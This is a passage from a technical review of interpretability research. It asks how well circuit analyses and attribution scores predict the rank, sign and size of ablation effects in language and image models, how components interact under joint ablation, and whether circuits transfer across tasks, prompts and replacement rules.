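Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and most of their correlations were higher than 0.72. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate from an ordinary run how much each component adds to the attention scores of later heads and to the inputs of later MLP blocks. For attention, they took the standard deviation of this contribution across token positions, since adding the same amount at every position does not change the attention pattern. They gave each component two scores by summing these figures separately over all later heads and all later MLP blocks.

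They calculated the scores on 1,000 sentences from the Pile, a public collection of text. To test the scores, they subtracted one component's output from the input to either all later attention layers or all later MLP blocks, and measured the change in perplexity on 200 other sentences. Both the interventions and the sentences were new. They did this in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows the average Spearman correlation among components in the same layer.

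| Model | Components knocked out | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The total works out to five components from every layer but the last, plus the embedding that feeds the first layer. With only five components to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90, and two separate swaps lower it to 0.80. So in a typical layer of the largest model, about one or two neighbouring pairs were in the wrong order. Chance can't explain an average this high over 31 layers.

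But Chen and colleagues chose five components spread across the range of scores in each layer, and these are easier to rank than five with similar scores. In the largest model, the scores and the effects both covered four to five orders of magnitude.

They didn't compare their scores with any other predictor in this test, even an obvious one like the size of each component's output. Doubling a component's output doubles its score, and removing a larger output is also likely to do more damage, so ranking components by output size alone might work nearly as well. Kousar and Zia found that shuffled ablations did almost as much damage as real ones in one image classifier, which makes this a realistic possibility.

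Because the scores are never negative, the test couldn't check predictions of an effect's direction. The scores also come from general text, and a component that matters for text in general may not matter for a particular task. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they used a related method to trace which heads feed the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. One first-layer head, which isn't part of the published IOI circuit, got 13.9% of the credit on IOI prompts and 14.4% on matching prompts with no repeated name. A duplicate-token head in the fourth layer got 4.4% on IOI prompts and 0.2% on the others. The first-layer head therefore contributes more than the duplicate-token head on IOI prompts, but its contribution has little to do with the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large contribution doesn't show that a component is necessary, and they leave open whether contributions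 can predict the effects of interventions more generally.

### The sign of a single ablation

Guo and colleagues predicted the direction of effects most accurately, getting 91% to 97% of signs right using a gradient and no circuit. Their ablations covered prompts from several kinds of task, including factual recall, IOI and simple arithmetic.

The probes got only 17% to 35% of the signs right, but this understates their accuracy because the scoring rule counts a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma-2 models, the probe predicted almost no effect for 29% to 37% of the selected features even though the gradient predicted a real one. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, the only position the probe reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened for only 4% of the selected features, but the probe still got only 35% of the signs right. Zeros may therefore explain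 less of its failure there, although the Llama sample had only 23 selected cases.

Reading every position wouldn't fully solve the problem. If two numbers inside a model are equal on every prompt, a probe can't show which one the output depends on, just as ordinary runs couldn't distinguish a, b and c in the toy model when they were always equal.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across prompts, data from ordinary runs can't determine the size or even the sign of the effect without other knowledge of how the model responds. A gradient avoids this problem because it measures how the output responds to a change in that direction.

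The gradient also accurately predicted the size of the effect for small changes. Guo and colleagues moved activations by a quarter of their usual variation, and in every model the median ratio of the true effect to the gradient's prediction was within 0.1% of 1. The probe's predictions were typically about 130 to 400 times too large. The gradient's success was almost guaranteed because the changes were so small. An ablation is usually a bigger change and so a harder test. The gradient's average error was smaller than the probe's in all four models, but the probe was such a poor predictor that this doesn't show how accurately the gradient predicted sizes.

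### Blind tests in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) tested signed predictions in FLUX.1 schnell, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise, here in four steps. The model has one stream of activations for the text and another for the image. The researchers built attribution graphs with both positive and negative edges, so the graphs can show one feature suppressing another.

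They used the graphs to form hypotheses, then multiplied the activations of chosen features by some factor and generated new pictures. A factor of 0 ablates a feature, and a factor of −30 flips its sign and makes it 30 times as large. Annotators compared each new picture with the one generated from the same starting noise without the intervention. They chose from a fixed list of answers and didn't know which intervention had produced the picture. The table gives results for five interventions, some on one feature and some on a small group of features with the same role.

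| Intervention | Result expected from the graph | Pictures with that result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the cat features on a cat prompt | The cat disappears | 32 of 36 |
| Suppress the text stream's cat features in the first two steps | The cat disappears | 26 of 36 |
| Suppress the same features in the last two steps | The cat stays | 36 of 36 |
| On a dog prompt, reverse a feature that holds the cat features down | No cat appears, because the dog features are still active | 36 of 36 |
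| Suppress two features with little influence on a reflection feature | The picture stays the same | 85 of 85 |

The directions are right in most cases, but some of these predictions were easy. The name of a cat feature already suggests that suppressing it will remove the cat. Earlier work had established that image generators rely on the text mostly in the early steps, so the difference between early and late suppression was predictable without a graph. "No cat appears" would also be the right prediction for most features in the model.

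The last row is more informative because it has a direct comparison. The graph for a feature that responds to reflections had one dominant source in the previous layer. Suppressing that source removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. The two features in the last row are in the same layer as the dominant source, but their direct contributions were about 1% as large, and suppressing them at the same strength changed nothing. This is good evidence that the contributions in the graph can separate important sources from unimportant ones. But a contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight, so the two features may simply have been less active. Controls with matching activations would have ruled this out.

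Another prediction concerned the kind of change. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contained features that respond to the words "baseball bat" and others that respond to related words such as "glove" and "batter". Mazur and colleagues suppressed five features of each kind on 16 prompts, three times per prompt. Suppressing the related features left an object of the right shape without its identity, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of the pictures. Suppressing the features for the words themselves did this in 27.1%, and more often removed or replaced the object. A ranking by activation on the words "baseball bat" would have missed the related features.

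The researchers also compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red in the image stream and three features from the text stream, chosen in different ways, on eight prompts with 30 pictures each.

| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
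|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| No extra features, only the one for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over the co-activation method in producing the requested colour was 5.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but they still destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures for "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The graph's lead was larger in two other image generators, FLUX.1 dev and SD3.5-medium, where a vision-language model judged the pictures instead of a person. This comparison changes four features at once, so it tests whether a graph identifies useful features, not whether it predicts what each one does.

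Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, so the examples aren't a random sample. They say they didn't select graphs by whether the intervention later worked, which removes the most serious source of bias. Still, the success rates apply only to graphs that people found easy to interpret.

The experiments provide no evidence about how well circuits predict the size of an effect. The factors in the suppression tests ranged from −15 to −80, far beyond an ablation, and most tests used only one or two strengths. The graph did not predict how strong an intervention would need to be.

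### Rank, sign and size together

The table sets out what each study tested.

| Study | Rank | Sign | Size | Rival predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, single features | 0.72 | Only in case studies | Not tested | Direct edges and activation, for effects on the output only |
| Ameisen and colleagues, whole model | Not tested | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer | Error of about 0.4 after one layer, then much worse | Features that write to one layer |
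| Chen and colleagues | 0.72 to 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Guo and colleagues, gradient without a circuit | Not the main test | 91% to 97% | Very accurate for small changes | Probe |
| Mazur and colleagues | One comparison of strong and weak sources | Mostly right in chosen examples | Not tested | Choosing features by activation |

None of these studies scored a circuit's predictions of effect rank, sign and size, all three, on the same interventions. Their results can't simply be combined, because the accurate signs come from a gradient and the accurate rankings come from scores that have no sign. A graph with a correlation of 0.72 might get nearly all the signs right or only a little over half.

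The edges in an attribution graph are also built from gradients, calculated with the attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, so the signs of direct effects may be about as accurate as those that Guo and colleagues measured. The signs of indirect effects are less certain, because a path's sign is the product of the signs of its edges, and one wrong edge reverses it. If each edge independently had the right sign 94% of the time, a path of four edges would have the right sign about 80% of the time, including cases in which two or four wrong edges cancel out. When paths have opposite signs, as in the example with P and Q, the direction of the total effect also depends on the size of each path's effect.

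Testing this would require few new experiments. The graphs by Ameisen and colleagues already have signed edges, and the ablations on the 20 prompts gave a signed change for every later feature. The researchers could add up the signed paths, use some of the ablations to set the scale, and compare how well these sums and a plain gradient predict the results of the remaining ablations.

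## Can a circuit predict what happens when several parts are changed at once?

Adding up the effects of single ablations does not reliably predict the effect of ablating several parts at once. A circuit diagram can help because it suggests which parts depend on each other and whether the joint effect will be larger or smaller than the sum. But researchers have mostly drawn these conclusions after seeing the joint results, and the most accurate numerical predictions come from formulas fitted to other joint ablations.

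The effect of changing each part alone, however accurately measured, doesn't determine the effect of changing several at once. For example, suppose a toy model outputs the larger of two inputs, y = max(a, b), with a = b = 2. Setting either input to zero leaves y at 2, because the other is still 2. The additive prediction, which is the sum of the separate effects, is therefore 0. But setting both to zero takes y from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. A model that always outputs 2 would have the same single effects but a joint effect of 0.

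The difference is the interaction term:

interaction = joint effect − sum of the single effects

This is also the amount by which one part's effect changes once the other part is gone. In the toy model, zeroing b has no effect while a is 2 and an effect of −2 once a is 0, so the interaction is −2. Researchers borrow names from logic gates for the basic arrangements, here with a = b = 2:

| Arrangement | Formula | Zero a | Zero b | Additive prediction | Zero both | Interaction |
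|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + b | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| OR-like | max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| AND-like | min(a, b) | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | +2 |

In an OR-like arrangement, either part can do the job alone, so losing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In an AND-like arrangement, the job needs both parts, as with two steps in a chain, so once one is lost, losing the other does no further damage. This assumes that both parts raise the score.

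*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that any joint effect splits exactly into the single effects plus one interaction for every pair, trio and larger group. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 26 single effects, 325 pair interactions and 2,600 three-way interactions. Including the larger groups, there are 67,108,863 terms, one for every set of heads that could be ablated.

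Interactions arise because attention, normalisation and the MLP blocks process the residual stream nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied a related interaction, between one component and all the signals that bypass it. This interaction is zero if the rest of the model responds linearly to the change, and it must be small if the replacement activation is close enough to the original. It was practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles hand-written programs into transformers. Additive predictions may therefore look better on such models than they would on a trained language model.

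### How a failed prediction revealed the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in the IOI circuit because a joint ablation had an unexpected result. If the three name movers write the right name to the output, ablating all three should remove most of the logit difference, but the difference barely fell. Wang and colleagues then looked for other heads with a noticeable direct effect on the logit difference after this ablation, and added eight of them to the circuit as backups.

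In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation and measured how much each group of heads directly pushed the model's output towards the right name.

| | Normal model | Name movers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Direct contribution of the 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Direct contribution of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
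| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Based on the name movers' direct contributions, ablating them should have lowered the logit difference by about 2.5, but it fell by only 0.28. The backups offset 1.11 of the expected loss, and the other 133 heads offset 1.16. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which probably had less to suppress once the name movers were ablated. When Gong and colleagues ablated the backups together with the name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

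This is an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate when one is ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found it in other language models and named it the Hydra effect. In the same year, McDougall and colleagues described the negative name movers as performing copy suppression, in which they lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have begun to copy. Ablating those earlier heads weakens the suppression, which partly makes up for the loss. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda showed that normalisation also contributes, because removing one component's output can shrink the divisor and so scale up the other outputs.

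However, normalisation doesn't explain most of the IOI backup effect. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their normal values, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much after the name movers were removed.

Some of the heads labeled "backup" don't behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each of the eight, first with the name movers working and then without them. For four of the heads, the effect changed by less than 0.03. Head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10, counting from zero) went from −0.05 to −0.31, as a backup should. Head 11.2 went from +0.36 to −0.24, so it hurts the normal model and helps the damaged one. Differences in method may explain part of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues chose the heads by their direct effect on the output, using mean ablation, whereas these figures are total effects under resampling. Still, predictions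 based on the label about the effect of ablating each head along with the name movers would have been wrong for several heads.

### Searching for backups by ablating twice

Suppose a model computes y = max(a, b) with a = 3 and b = 2, and ignores a third input, c. Zeroing either b or c leaves y unchanged, and the gradient is zero for both. But if a is set to zero, zeroing b lowers y from 2 to 0, while zeroing c still has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based only on each component's own activation, gradient and single ablation in the normal model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup, like b, from an irrelevant component, like c. The gradient estimates that predicted single ablations so well in the tests by Guo and colleagues can therefore miss a dormant backup entirely.

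Their own method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate twice:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the normal model and record how far the output moves.
2. Ablate the three name movers together, then ablate each candidate as well and record how much further the output moves.
3. Rank the candidates by how much the second figure exceeds the first.

With 141 candidates, this takes 283 runs per prompt. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately would take 567 runs and still miss interactions among three or more heads.

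On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.941 at separating the eight documented backups from other heads. Single ablations scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based method applied to the normal model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the normal model varied with that of the name movers did almost as well as conditional co-ablation, at 0.93, so these backups can also be found without joint ablations. Conditional co-ablation also depended on removing the right heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage they did, the score fell to about 0.40. The ranking was less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups, though some of the others may be backups that nobody had documented.

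Conditional co-ablation finds backups by running joint ablations, so those ablations can't serve as a held-out test. Gong and colleagues also tried a different intervention. They ablated the name movers and froze chosen heads at their normal outputs so that the heads couldn't respond to the ablation. If those heads normally compensate for the ablation, freezing them should make the logit difference fall further. It fell by 0.90 for the method's top eight heads, by 0.57 for the documented backups, and by an average of 0.27 for random sets. But it fell by 1.97 for a set of heads chosen only because they tend to be active along with the name movers. Freezing the method's heads had the predicted effect, but a larger drop evidently doesn't mean a better list of backups.

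They also checked whether the growth in a head's importance predicts how much repair is lost when that head is frozen. They tested four kinds of attention head and used different prompts for the two measurements. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so a head's behaviour under one joint intervention only weakly predicted its behaviour under another.

The method does better at repairing a circuit with missing parts. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, by 0.30 with the documented backups, and by 0.24 with the method's top eight heads. With random heads added instead, they differed by 0.50.

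### Reading an interaction off the diagram

A circuit diagram shows which parts feed which, so it can help predict the effect of ablating several parts together. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads pass their signal on through the S-inhibition heads. Ablating one head of each type should therefore do less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone, because the two losses partly overlap.

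Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured such pairs on 1,000 prompts, combining each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. They replaced activations with those from prompts that contain no repeated name. All 36 interactions were positive, as the diagram implies, but they ranged from +0.004 to +0.503, and the diagram does not show these sizes. The strongest interaction was between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Their single effects were −1.21 and −1.08, so the additive prediction is about −2.30. The interaction was +0.50, which makes the joint effect about −1.79.

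The S-inhibition heads also come before the negative name movers, yet all eight interactions between them were negative, from −0.11 to −0.63. Ablating a negative name mover raises the logit difference, but by less once an S-inhibition head is gone. For example, removing head 8.6 reduced the gain from ablating head 10.7 from +1.25 to +0.62. In both cases removing the earlier head weakens the later one, but the sign of the interaction depends on whether the later head raises or lowers the logit difference. A negative interaction therefore doesn't always mean that two parts can replace each other. Someone who knew the order of the heads and the direction of each head's effect could have predicted all 44 signs, but nobody recorded such a forecast beforehand.

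Results for the Greater-Than circuit are more mixed. The published account describes the first four MLP blocks (numbered 0 to 3) as a chain in which each block relies on those before it, except that block 2 doesn't rely on block 1. Blocks in a chain should have positive interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, scoring the model by the average logit of the valid years minus the average logit of the invalid years.

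| Blocks ablated together | Sign implied by the chain | Measured interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Positive | +0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | Positive | +0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | Positive | +0.361 |
| 1 and 3 | Positive | +0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | Positive | −0.134 |
| 1 and 2 | Unclear | −0.216 |

Four of the five implied signs were right, and all six signs stayed the same under resampling. The one wrong sign shows that block 2 can partly substitute for block 3, which is missing from the published account. Block 2 can also substitute for block 1. Ablating block 1 alone had an effect of −0.374 and ablating block 2 alone had an effect of −0.517, which add up to −0.891. Ablating both had an effect of −1.107, so adding the single effects underestimated the joint effect by about a fifth.

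Whole circuits interact with the rest of the model too. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit at every position lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would lower it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68, less than when the circuit alone was ablated. The other heads therefore raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness test can't detect this reversal because it always leaves the circuit intact.

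### Predicting unseen combinations

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, comes closest to the kind of test needed here, with a model fitted on some joint ablations and scored on others. The title compares the method to a medical scan, which reconstructs the inside of a body from many partial views. Each partial view here is a mask, a list of the components to ablate together. If a mask contains heads 2 and 5, the result gives only their combined effect, but enough overlapping masks make it possible to work out the separate effects. In symbols,

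y = Ax + w

where each row of A records one mask, x contains the unknown effects, y the measured results and w whatever the formula misses. A large w on new masks is a sign that the formula lacks something, such as interactions.

For IOI, Erramilli used 13 heads: the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers. The experiment went like this:

1. Measure the average logit difference under 240 masks (one of them empty), using mean ablation and 256 pairs of names in a single prompt template.
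2. Divide the masks into five parts. Fit the formula on four parts, predict the results for the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.
3. Start with an additive formula in which each group has its own curve. Removing four backups can then cost more than twice as much as removing two, but the cost can't depend on what happened to the other groups.
4. Add interaction terms. Each one multiplies the share of one group that the mask removes by the share of another.

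The table gives the results on held-out masks. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average result.

| Formula | Average error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| With name mover × backup | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| With name mover × negative name mover | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| With backup × negative name mover | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| With all three | 0.236 | 0.907 |

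The additive formula had an advantage over summing single effects because it was fitted to joint ablations, so it could partly account for interactions by averaging them. Adding all three terms still reduced its error by 39%. Most of the gain came from the interaction between name movers and negative name movers. Including it improved the predictions in all 200 splits of the masks that Erramilli tried.

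In a second experiment, Erramilli ablated whole groups in eight versions of the prompt and found an interaction that the additive formula leaves out. Removing the name movers had an average effect of −0.30, and removing the negative name movers had an effect of +2.27. The additive prediction for removing both is +1.97, but the actual effect was only +0.14, an interaction of −1.83. Copy suppression explains this well. Once the name movers are gone, the negative name movers have much less to suppress, so removing them brings little benefit.

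The interaction with the backups was also clear when whole groups were removed. On the original prompt template, removing the name movers had an effect of −0.46 and removing the backups had an effect of −0.35. Removing both had an effect of −1.87, more than twice the sum of −0.81. Including a term for this interaction reduced the error on held-out masks by only about 0.01, because few masks removed most of both groups. A good average score can therefore hide a large error on the joint ablation that matters most to the researcher, which is a reason to report such cases separately.

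After Erramilli subtracted the effects of single groups and the interactions between pairs, a three-way term remained, measuring 0.32 under mean ablation and 0.60 under zero ablation. The need for higher-order terms therefore depends partly on the replacement rule.

In another experiment, interactions made no detectable difference. Erramilli pushed the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model from Alibaba, along eight directions related to refusing harmful requests, each in a different layer. An additive formula predicted the change in the model's tendency to refuse with an R² of 0.983 on new combinations and new prompts. Adding all 28 pair terms barely changed the R² and did not lower the average error, though the study did not rule out an improvement of just over 5%. The type of intervention may explain the different result more than the model does, since a moderate push along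 a direction disturbs a network less than removing whole heads.

### When does the formula become a table of results?

Adding an interaction term to a formula can always improve its fit to the ablations used to estimate that term. With 13 heads, there are 8,191 possible ablations and 8,191 terms, so a formula with every term reproduces every result exactly. But that formula only restates the results, and estimating all its terms requires running every ablation.

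Three added terms are far from that. The held-out masks also help decide when to stop adding terms, because a useless term, such as backup × negative name mover, doesn't improve predictions for new masks. Erramilli recommends adding terms only if the held-out error is larger than measurement noise can explain and the larger formula reliably reduces it.

The rule works only if the held-out masks are different enough. If every mask, held-out ones included, ablates two heads together or not at all, a formula can pass equally well whether it attributes the damage to one head, the other, or their interaction. Distinguishing these formulas requires a mask that ablates only one of the two heads.

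A formula may also need interactions only because the researcher has chosen unhelpful parts. Erramilli used Tracr to build transformers that detect an A followed by a B. An additive formula explained only about half of the variation in the detector's output when the parts were "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B". Adding pair terms allowed the formula to explain all of it. For the same computation, the additive formula explained all of the variation without pair terms when the finished detector was included as a part. Researchers may therefore want to check whether a different set of parts would make interactions unnecessary before adding many of them.

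Even a short formula can depend very little on the circuit. In the IOI experiment, Erramilli used the circuit to divide the heads into three groups, then estimated every number in the formula from data. The additive formula didn't need the groups, since a version with one number per head did equally well (R² = 0.759). Sorting the 13 heads into random groups of three, eight and two and refitting the interaction terms could show whether the groups matter for those terms, but Erramilli did not report this comparison.

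A stricter test would hold out every mask that removes name movers and negative name movers together. The fitting data would then contain no information about their interaction, so anyone fitting a formula would have to omit the interaction term or guess it. The circuit, together with copy suppression, still implies a prediction without using any joint ablations. If the negative name movers only suppress what the name movers have copied, removing the negative name movers should change nothing once the name movers are gone. The joint effect should therefore equal that of removing the name movers alone, −0.30. The measured value was +0.14, so this prediction misses by 0.44, compared with 1.83 for the additive one. However, it was made after the result was known, and it ignores the names that the backups copy, which probably explains much of the remaining error.

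The same approach gives a less precise prediction for the name movers and their backups. The account implies that removing both groups will do more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It can't predict how much more, because it doesn't specify how strongly the backups respond when the name movers are removed.

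## Do the predictions hold for new tasks, prompts and intervention strengths?

Predictions from a circuit hold up well when questions are reworded, and in one large experiment they mostly held for rarer words. They are much less reliable for other tasks and other replacement rules. A stronger intervention at the same place can change the logits by about as much as expected without changing the answer. Some of these failures show that a claim about the circuit is false, while others show only that it applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests.

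### Ablating one task's circuit on another task

If a circuit explains how a model adds numbers, ablating it should harm addition more than it harms other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of a set of school science questions.

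The researchers ranked the model's parts with EAP-IG for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. The researchers then set the whole circuit to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the fall caused by a task's own circuit minus the average fall caused by the other five tasks' circuits. If the gap is zero, knowing which task a circuit came from doesn't help predict which task's accuracy will fall.

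They repeated this with a second search method, RelP (relevance patching), which calculates gradients by different rules, and with single MLP neurons instead of whole components. The last column of the table gives the share of a typical prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit.

| Parts | Search method | Gap with zero ablation (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) | Share in the task's circuit |
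|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The neuron circuits predict well which task will lose accuracy, except on IOI, where ablating the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged. But they leave out about 96% of the neurons the search selects for a typical prompt. The component circuits contain most of what the search selects, but they hardly predict which task will lose accuracy. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tried in one model, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

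The component circuits do badly because they are so similar across tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the search method affected the circuit more than the task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

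In the two Gemma models, the intervention also removed most of the MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two models. Ablating that many would probably ruin any task, and once accuracy is as low as it can go, the ablation can't reveal differences between tasks. The gap of 0.7 may therefore understate how much these circuits differ in what they do.

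In a more selective test, the researchers ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

These results refute the claim that a component circuit found this way is a mechanism specific to one task. They are consistent with the weaker claim that the task needs those components, because ablating an EAP-IG circuit did much more damage than ablating random components of the same types. They don't test Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which is in a different model and contains no MLP blocks.

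Circuits for different tasks can also share parts for good reason. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that about 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and they took this as a sign that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks. To support that interpretation, researchers also need to show that ablating the shared heads doesn't impair performance on unrelated tasks. Otherwise, the model may need those heads for every task.

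### New templates and rarer words

A circuit can fail on some prompts even within its own task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the IOI circuit fails systematically on certain ordinary inputs. The paper also describes later work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families by template. The same name mover head could carry entirely different signals in different templates while keeping its general role. A prediction based only on the role ("ablating this head will make the correct name less likely") might therefore hold for a new template even if a prediction about a particular signal does not.

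*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether finding different circuits for two kinds of prompt means that the model has two mechanisms. It uses a copying task in which the model sees a string of unrelated words, "A B C D", then some distracting words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of them. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

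In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. Someone might infer that the connections found only for rare words are there to handle rare words. That implies a prediction, which the researchers tested as follows:

1. Take the core, meaning the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions.
2. Add the connections that appear in only one condition's circuit.
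3. Compare the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the other four.

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others. In the smallest model, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. So the added connections help the model copy, but they help almost equally regardless of the words.

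A home advantage of about 2 points remained in each model. The researchers attribute it to resampling because it wasn't statistically significant under zero or mean ablation, but two details weaken that argument. Zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where no advantage could appear. Under mean ablation, the home advantage in those three models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant.

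The tests can find two mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the transformers used different components for the two rules, and the same test procedure then detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that looked different but worked across the bands.

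The researchers also tested an intervention they had not used in the search. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test is easier than it seems, because at the layers where the swap works best, the stream may already contain the finished answer, regardless of how the model computed it.

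One prediction failed in the largest model, where circuits found on the more common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on the rarer words. Circuits found on the rarer words reached 92.1% on the more common ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The common-word circuits leave out connections that matter more for rare words, so the failure limits where they apply but doesn't suggest that they describe the wrong mechanism.

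### The same neurons under two replacement rules

A group of neurons can pass almost every test under one replacement rule and have no effect under another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes such a case in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. For each question, the researcher picked 12 MLP neurons, mainly by the measured effect of setting each to zero, and tested all 4,096 of their subsets.

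Setting all 12 neurons to zero cut the logit difference between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Additive predictions for the subsets were nearly perfect (R² = 0.99). Rewording the question barely changed the ranking of the subsets, and zeroing the 12 neurons cut the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions. By the standards of the earlier sections, the predictions held extremely well for new combinations and new prompts.

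But giving the 12 neurons their values from a different capital question changed the logit difference by no more than about 1%. The neurons' outputs barely vary between questions, so resampling hardly changes them. They typically had a size of about 2.5 and differed from their average by only 0.12.

Both results are correct. Zero ablation shows that the model needs the neurons' usual output, but there's no sign that they carry information about France or Paris. Resampling therefore counts against the claim that these neurons hold the answer, but not against the claim that the model depends on them. A control with random neurons couldn't have distinguished the two claims, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

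The two rules can also give similar results. In a second experiment, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting a group of 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the intermediate one by a median of 131%, and replacing their values with those from another question cut it by 137%. A cut above 100% means the intermediate answer now scores higher than the right one.

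The researcher also chose groups of neurons for a more specific swap, which copies in their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while swapping random neurons never did. The swap also worked on rewordings of the same question. But on questions about other subjects, swapping the same neurons cut the lead by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the questions they were chosen for.

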